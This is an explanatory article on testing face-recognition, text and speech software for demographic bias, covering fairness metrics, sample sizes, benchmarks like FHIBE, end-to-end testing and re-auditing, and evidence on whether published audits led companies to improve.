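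For face matching, there is an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10. As Linghu and colleagues describe it, testers apply one threshold to everyone and report two rates for each group: the false match rate and the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher rejects. They then summarise how unequal each rate is with a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. For D groups, the formula is:

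Gini = D ÷ (D − 1) × sum of differences ÷ (2 × D² × average rate)

Suppose three groups each have 1 false match per 10,000 pairs and a fourth has 5. Counting each pair of groups in both directions, the differences in their rates add up to 24, and the average rate is 2. The coefficient is 4/3 × 24 ÷ 64, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every rate were ten times as high, and it doesn't show which group has the most errors, so the developers still need to look at each group's rate. According to Linghu and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST has concluded that no existing measure covers every aspect of fairness.

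### How many people to test

Suppose the detector misses 10% of faces in one group and 5% in another. The usual formula for the number of people a test needs from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which a test of two equally well-served groups would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people from each group. With only 100 from each, the test would miss the difference nearly three times in four.

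| True error rates | People needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,310 |

More accurate components need larger test samples because their errors are rarer. Making more comparisons also increases the required sample size, which rises from 430 to about 730 if developers make ten comparisons and use a 0.5% significance level for each to limit false alarms.

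A component can make no errors in a small test of a demographic group and still have a high error rate for that group. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For nine cases, that chance is 5% when p is about 28%, so a test with no errors is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 28% (a one-sided 95% bound). For larger tests, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

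Even a large dataset can have too few people from one group to test reliably. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna et al., 2026) tested an image model on 25,416 pictures from FACET, Meta's fairness dataset. Only 55 showed people labelled as non-binary, with no more than ten in any occupation. The statistical tests required at least 20 pictures per group in each occupation, so they excluded non-binary people. This avoided publishing a meaningless number but left the model's performance for that group unknown.

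The calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but several pictures of the same person are not. Suppose the developers take six pictures each of 72 people, about 430 in all, and errors on the same person's pictures have a correlation of 0.5. Those pictures provide about as much information as single pictures of 123 different people (430 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5)). The developers would learn more by recruiting more people than by taking more pictures of each.

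### Testing the component alone

The developers can next run the detector and the matcher on public test sets to compare several components with little effort before they build anything. One of the most detailed is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues created at Sony AI. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures at any time. They reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with details such as hairstyle and lighting. Annotators outlined each face and body and marked up to 33 points on each person, such as an eye or a foot.

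Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images for FHIBE and rejected almost two-thirds of them, mostly for poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs of fraud. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Few gym chains could afford to build such a dataset, but anyone who accepts the terms can download FHIBE for free.

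Even in FHIBE, combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, which may show only one or two people. A detector could find every face in a typical group's images and still have a true miss rate above 28% for that group. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people.

In one study, two popular face detectors performed worst on different groups. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with skin type II, which is fairly light, and MTCNN did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV. MTCNN did best on women of African ancestry with type II. Across all the tasks in the study, older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often among the worst-served groups. Developers therefore have good reason to test those groups, but they could not have predicted from the overall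 pattern which group a particular detector would fail.

The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. The face detectors were more accurate for women than for men, and hair was one significant reason for RetinaFace's gap. Men with no visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to find, while women with no visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Face matchers did worse on women, which the researchers traced to greater variety in hairstyles. The gym's developers should therefore test with bald men and with women who have changed their hair since they joined. Simply adding more men and women to the test might not reveal either problem.

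### When two benchmarks disagree

Person detectors, which look for whole bodies, were more accurate for people with darker skin when tested on FHIBE and for people with lighter skin when tested on FACET. A developer who used only one of these datasets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the pictures in the other, and might have spent money improving results for the group that was already better served.

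Xiang and colleagues found that errors were linked to features such as lying down, hugging someone, the shape of the picture and the number of visible body points. One detector, Faster R-CNN, did better when more of the body was visible. Among pictures with many visible body points, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. This suggests hidden body parts caused much of the gap between skin tones, though a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures.

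A benchmark result depends on the benchmark's pictures as well as the component. When two benchmarks disagree, developers should find out how their pictures differ and give more weight to the one whose pictures look more like those their product will handle. People in the FHIBE benchmark tend to be near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models did better on it than on pictures from the web. Error rates measured on FHIBE may be too low for a security camera in a crowded station, but more realistic for someone standing in front of a tablet.

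*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists other limits of the dataset. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. People with lighter skin are under-represented, the reverse of the usual skew, and so are older people. The terms of use also forbid testing some products with the dataset, including law-enforcement tools and certain high-risk systems for education and work. A company that makes exam software may therefore need a different dataset.

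### Other test sets and toolkits

The best test set depends on the task.

| Test set | Contents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people | Few images in the smallest groups |
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | All filmed in five US cities |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries | Mostly head and shoulders, indoors |
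| FairFace | Photographs labelled by race | No record of who is in each picture |

The videos in Casual Conversations show people's heads and shoulders, much as a webcam or the gym's tablet would, so they aren't useful for testing a body detector. Participants in both versions of the dataset stated their own age and gender, while annotators judged their skin tone. FairFace can help test a face detector, although Proctorio objected that the dataset's pictures were unlike those from a webcam. It isn't suitable for testing a matcher, because that requires at least two pictures known to show the same person.

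Free toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 calculate error rates by group and the gaps between them. The developer supplies the correct answers, the model's answers and each person's group. Both toolkits also include methods for reducing a gap, but they can't detect whether the test has too few people or whether the group labels are wrong. *CIFA* (2026) notes that neither toolkit searches for badly served groups that the developer hasn't listed, which the paper's own rival method tries to do.

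### Changing one word at a time

Developers of text software can make their own test from templates. They insert a name typical of one group into each of a few hundred real messages and run the model. Then they replace it with a name typical of another group and run the model again. They can do the same with countries or religions. They should use many names from each group, because a model may react to one name for reasons unrelated to the group. They should also swap names within a group to see how much the results vary when the group stays the same.

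Comparing two versions of the same message takes far fewer cases than comparing separate messages. Suppose a model marks 24% of customer complaints as urgent with one set of names and 20% with another. The name changes the result for 8% of complaints: 6% are marked urgent only with the first set, and 2% only with the second. Developers would need about 390 complaints, each tested with a name from both sets, to have 80% power to detect this difference. If they used different complaints for each set, they would need nearly 1,700 per set.

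*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used this method to test language models from five providers. The models decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities got more money. This preference would favour demographic groups more likely to attend those universities, although it is not a demographic bias in itself.

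Dialect is harder to test because a developer has to rewrite the whole sentence. A speaker of the dialect should check that both versions mean the same thing and sound natural. For speech, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes a test in which a speech generator reads the same 120 texts in 24 voices that vary by gender, age and accent. Differences in wording can't explain the results, but artificial voices may be easier or harder to understand than real people with the same accent.

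Templates work well for finding spurious correlations and stereotypes, but less well for detecting under-representation, because people in a group differ from others in more than their names. A company whose customers write in several dialects still needs to test with real messages from them.

### Testing the finished product

The gym's developers now have to test the whole system at the actual door, using the threshold they plan to use after release. Small gaps in two components can add up. Suppose the detector misses 1% of lighter-skinned members and 6% of darker-skinned members, and the matcher then rejects 2% of the remaining lighter-skinned members and 3% of the remaining darker-skinned members. The system would lock out about 3% of the first group and 8.8% of the second.

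Testing the matcher alone would have missed most of this gap. Audits of other face software can have the same weakness. When Raji and Buolamwini tested commercial services that guess a person's sex, they left out any face that a service failed to detect.

The choice of confidence threshold can also change the result a great deal. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of that test, counting only answers in which its system had at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM's figure would be useful only to a customer who also ignored the less confident answers.

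The developers should also measure outcomes that matter to the member, such as whether the door opens within ten seconds. If staff can let people in, they should record how often each group needs that help.

### Setting a limit and testing again

Developers should set the release limit before testing, when they don't yet know which limit would be convenient. A company could meet a limit on the gap between groups simply by making the product worse for the better-served group.

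A better rule requires the upper 95% bound on the failure rate to be below 5% for every group. With 430 people in a group, the system would pass if it failed for at most 13 of them, or 3%. With 50 people, it could not pass even with no failures, because the bound would still be 5.8%. The right limit depends on what happens after a failure. A gym member can ring a bell if the system fails, but a missed name in a hospital record may expose a patient's identity.

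If the system fails, the developers can replace a component, add a lamp or keep the old key cards. They then need to retest all the same groups, because a repair that helps one group can harm another. Yasser and colleagues switched off parts of an image model that carried gender bias, and found that this could push its predictions towards another gender instead of making them neutral.

Any later update is a reason to repeat the test. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings to find people whom only the new version fails, even if the average has improved. Repeating the test doesn't have to take much work once it is automated. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a reusable test that sent about five million queries to five commercial content-moderation services.

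Developers who use a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. Facchini repeated the investment test over 13 months, up to October 2026. Of the four models tested in the first round, the providers had retired two and no longer offered another through the route used for the test. The fourth had the same name and still showed a preference for elite universities, but that preference was about four-fifths as large as before.

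The providers gave between zero and six months' notice. An annual audit, such as the one New York City requires for hiring software, could therefore describe a model that no longer exists. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each answer.

### Consent and guessed labels

A company may object that it doesn't know its customers' ethnicity and shouldn't ask. It can instead pay volunteers to describe themselves, but they take on some risk. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) warns that efforts to include more people from under-represented groups can expose them to surveillance or exploitation. It cites IBM's Diversity in Faces, which was built from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset.

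Requiring consent also leaves gaps in test data. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the leader of the FHIBE project says her team left out children to protect their privacy and rights, although including them would have made the dataset more useful. A school that buys face software therefore can't use FHIBE to test how well the software works for pupils.

Payment can attract fraud too. FHIBE's suppliers offered more for pictures of people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in somebody else's pictures. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online by hand for a sample of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14.

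Some testers guess people's demographic group from a photograph or a name instead of asking them. Wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups' error rates look smaller. If a tenth of the labels are wrong in each of two equally large groups, true miss rates of 10% and 5% will appear as 9.5% and 5.5%. Detecting the gap then takes about 680 people from each group instead of 430. The distortion is less predictable if the guesses are worse for one group, or if the guessing software has the same blind spot as the product.

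### Groups nobody listed

No list of groups to test is complete. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because face-analysis software had locked them out of their accounts. An audit that compared only skin tones and two sexes would not have found the problem.

To find such groups, the gym's developers could record whether each volunteer has glasses, a beard or visible hair, then train a simple model to predict from these features which attempts fail. Xiang and colleagues used a similar method to identify the features linked to errors. With enough features, some will correlate with the errors by chance, so the developers should check any pattern on new people before acting on it.

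Users can find problems too, if the company gives them an easy way to report them and someone reads what they send. The company can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because people who were locked out may leave without filing one. But a few similar complaints may be enough reason to add the affected group to the next test.

A fairness benchmark can also become a new default. If developers try 20 detectors on FHIBE and keep the one with the smallest gap, part of that detector's advantage will probably be luck, and later products will all suit FHIBE's mix of people and pictures. The ban on training with FHIBE doesn't prevent this. Xiang told AIhub that FHIBE is not "the end-all, be-all" and that she hopes developers will use it as a first step. The gym's developers could choose a detector with FHIBE, then check it on volunteers whose pictures weren't used to make the choice.

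### Whether published audits lead to improvements

The best-known evidence comes from the three companies named in *Gender Shades*, whose services Raji and Buolamwini retested in August 2018. Since May 2017, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies might have improved without the publicity, since face software was improving generally. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named, did much worse, but nobody had run the same test on them in 2017, so it's unclear whether they had improved more slowly.

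In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues compared systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of two sexes and two skin tones. Public audits had already measured how well Microsoft's and Amazon's systems guessed people's sex, but none had included Clarifai's.

| Company | Earlier public audit | Largest gap in guessing sex | Largest gap in guessing age |
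|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon had done far worse on darker-skinned women in the 2018 audit. The celebrity pictures may have been easier, but Clarifai still had a large gap on them, which makes it more likely that the audit affected Amazon. The age results suggest that companies fix the particular task an audit covers. However, twenty people per group is a small sample, and Clarifai's smaller gap in guessing age doesn't mean it does the task well, because it was right only 55% of the time overall.

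Regular public tests may produce broader improvements. NIST publishes results for face software that companies submit, and its *FRTE Demographics* page lists face-matching errors by age, sex and race. In 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias in face matching had decreased, though NIST found it hard to measure by how much. In May 2026, the same outlet's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between groups were also shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms. These trends don't prove that the tests caused the improvement, and a free component that a company downloads may not appear in NIST's results.

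Speech recognition has improved unevenly since the 2020 audit of five commercial services. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which may report the same evaluation, found that systems could get better at minority accents and still do worse on them than on standard ones. Suppliers may have improved their systems since the audit, as Walia and colleagues suggest, without closing the gap.

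Some companies have withdrawn a feature instead of improving it. Twitter used software to crop pictures for previews. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both found that the software favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most previews. Those previews then showed the whole picture, so they no longer needed accurate cropping software.

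Companies seldom publish such problems themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US financial regulator. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next regular filing, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. These filings are for investors, so a company can leave out a fault that harms users if it is unlikely to affect the company's finances.
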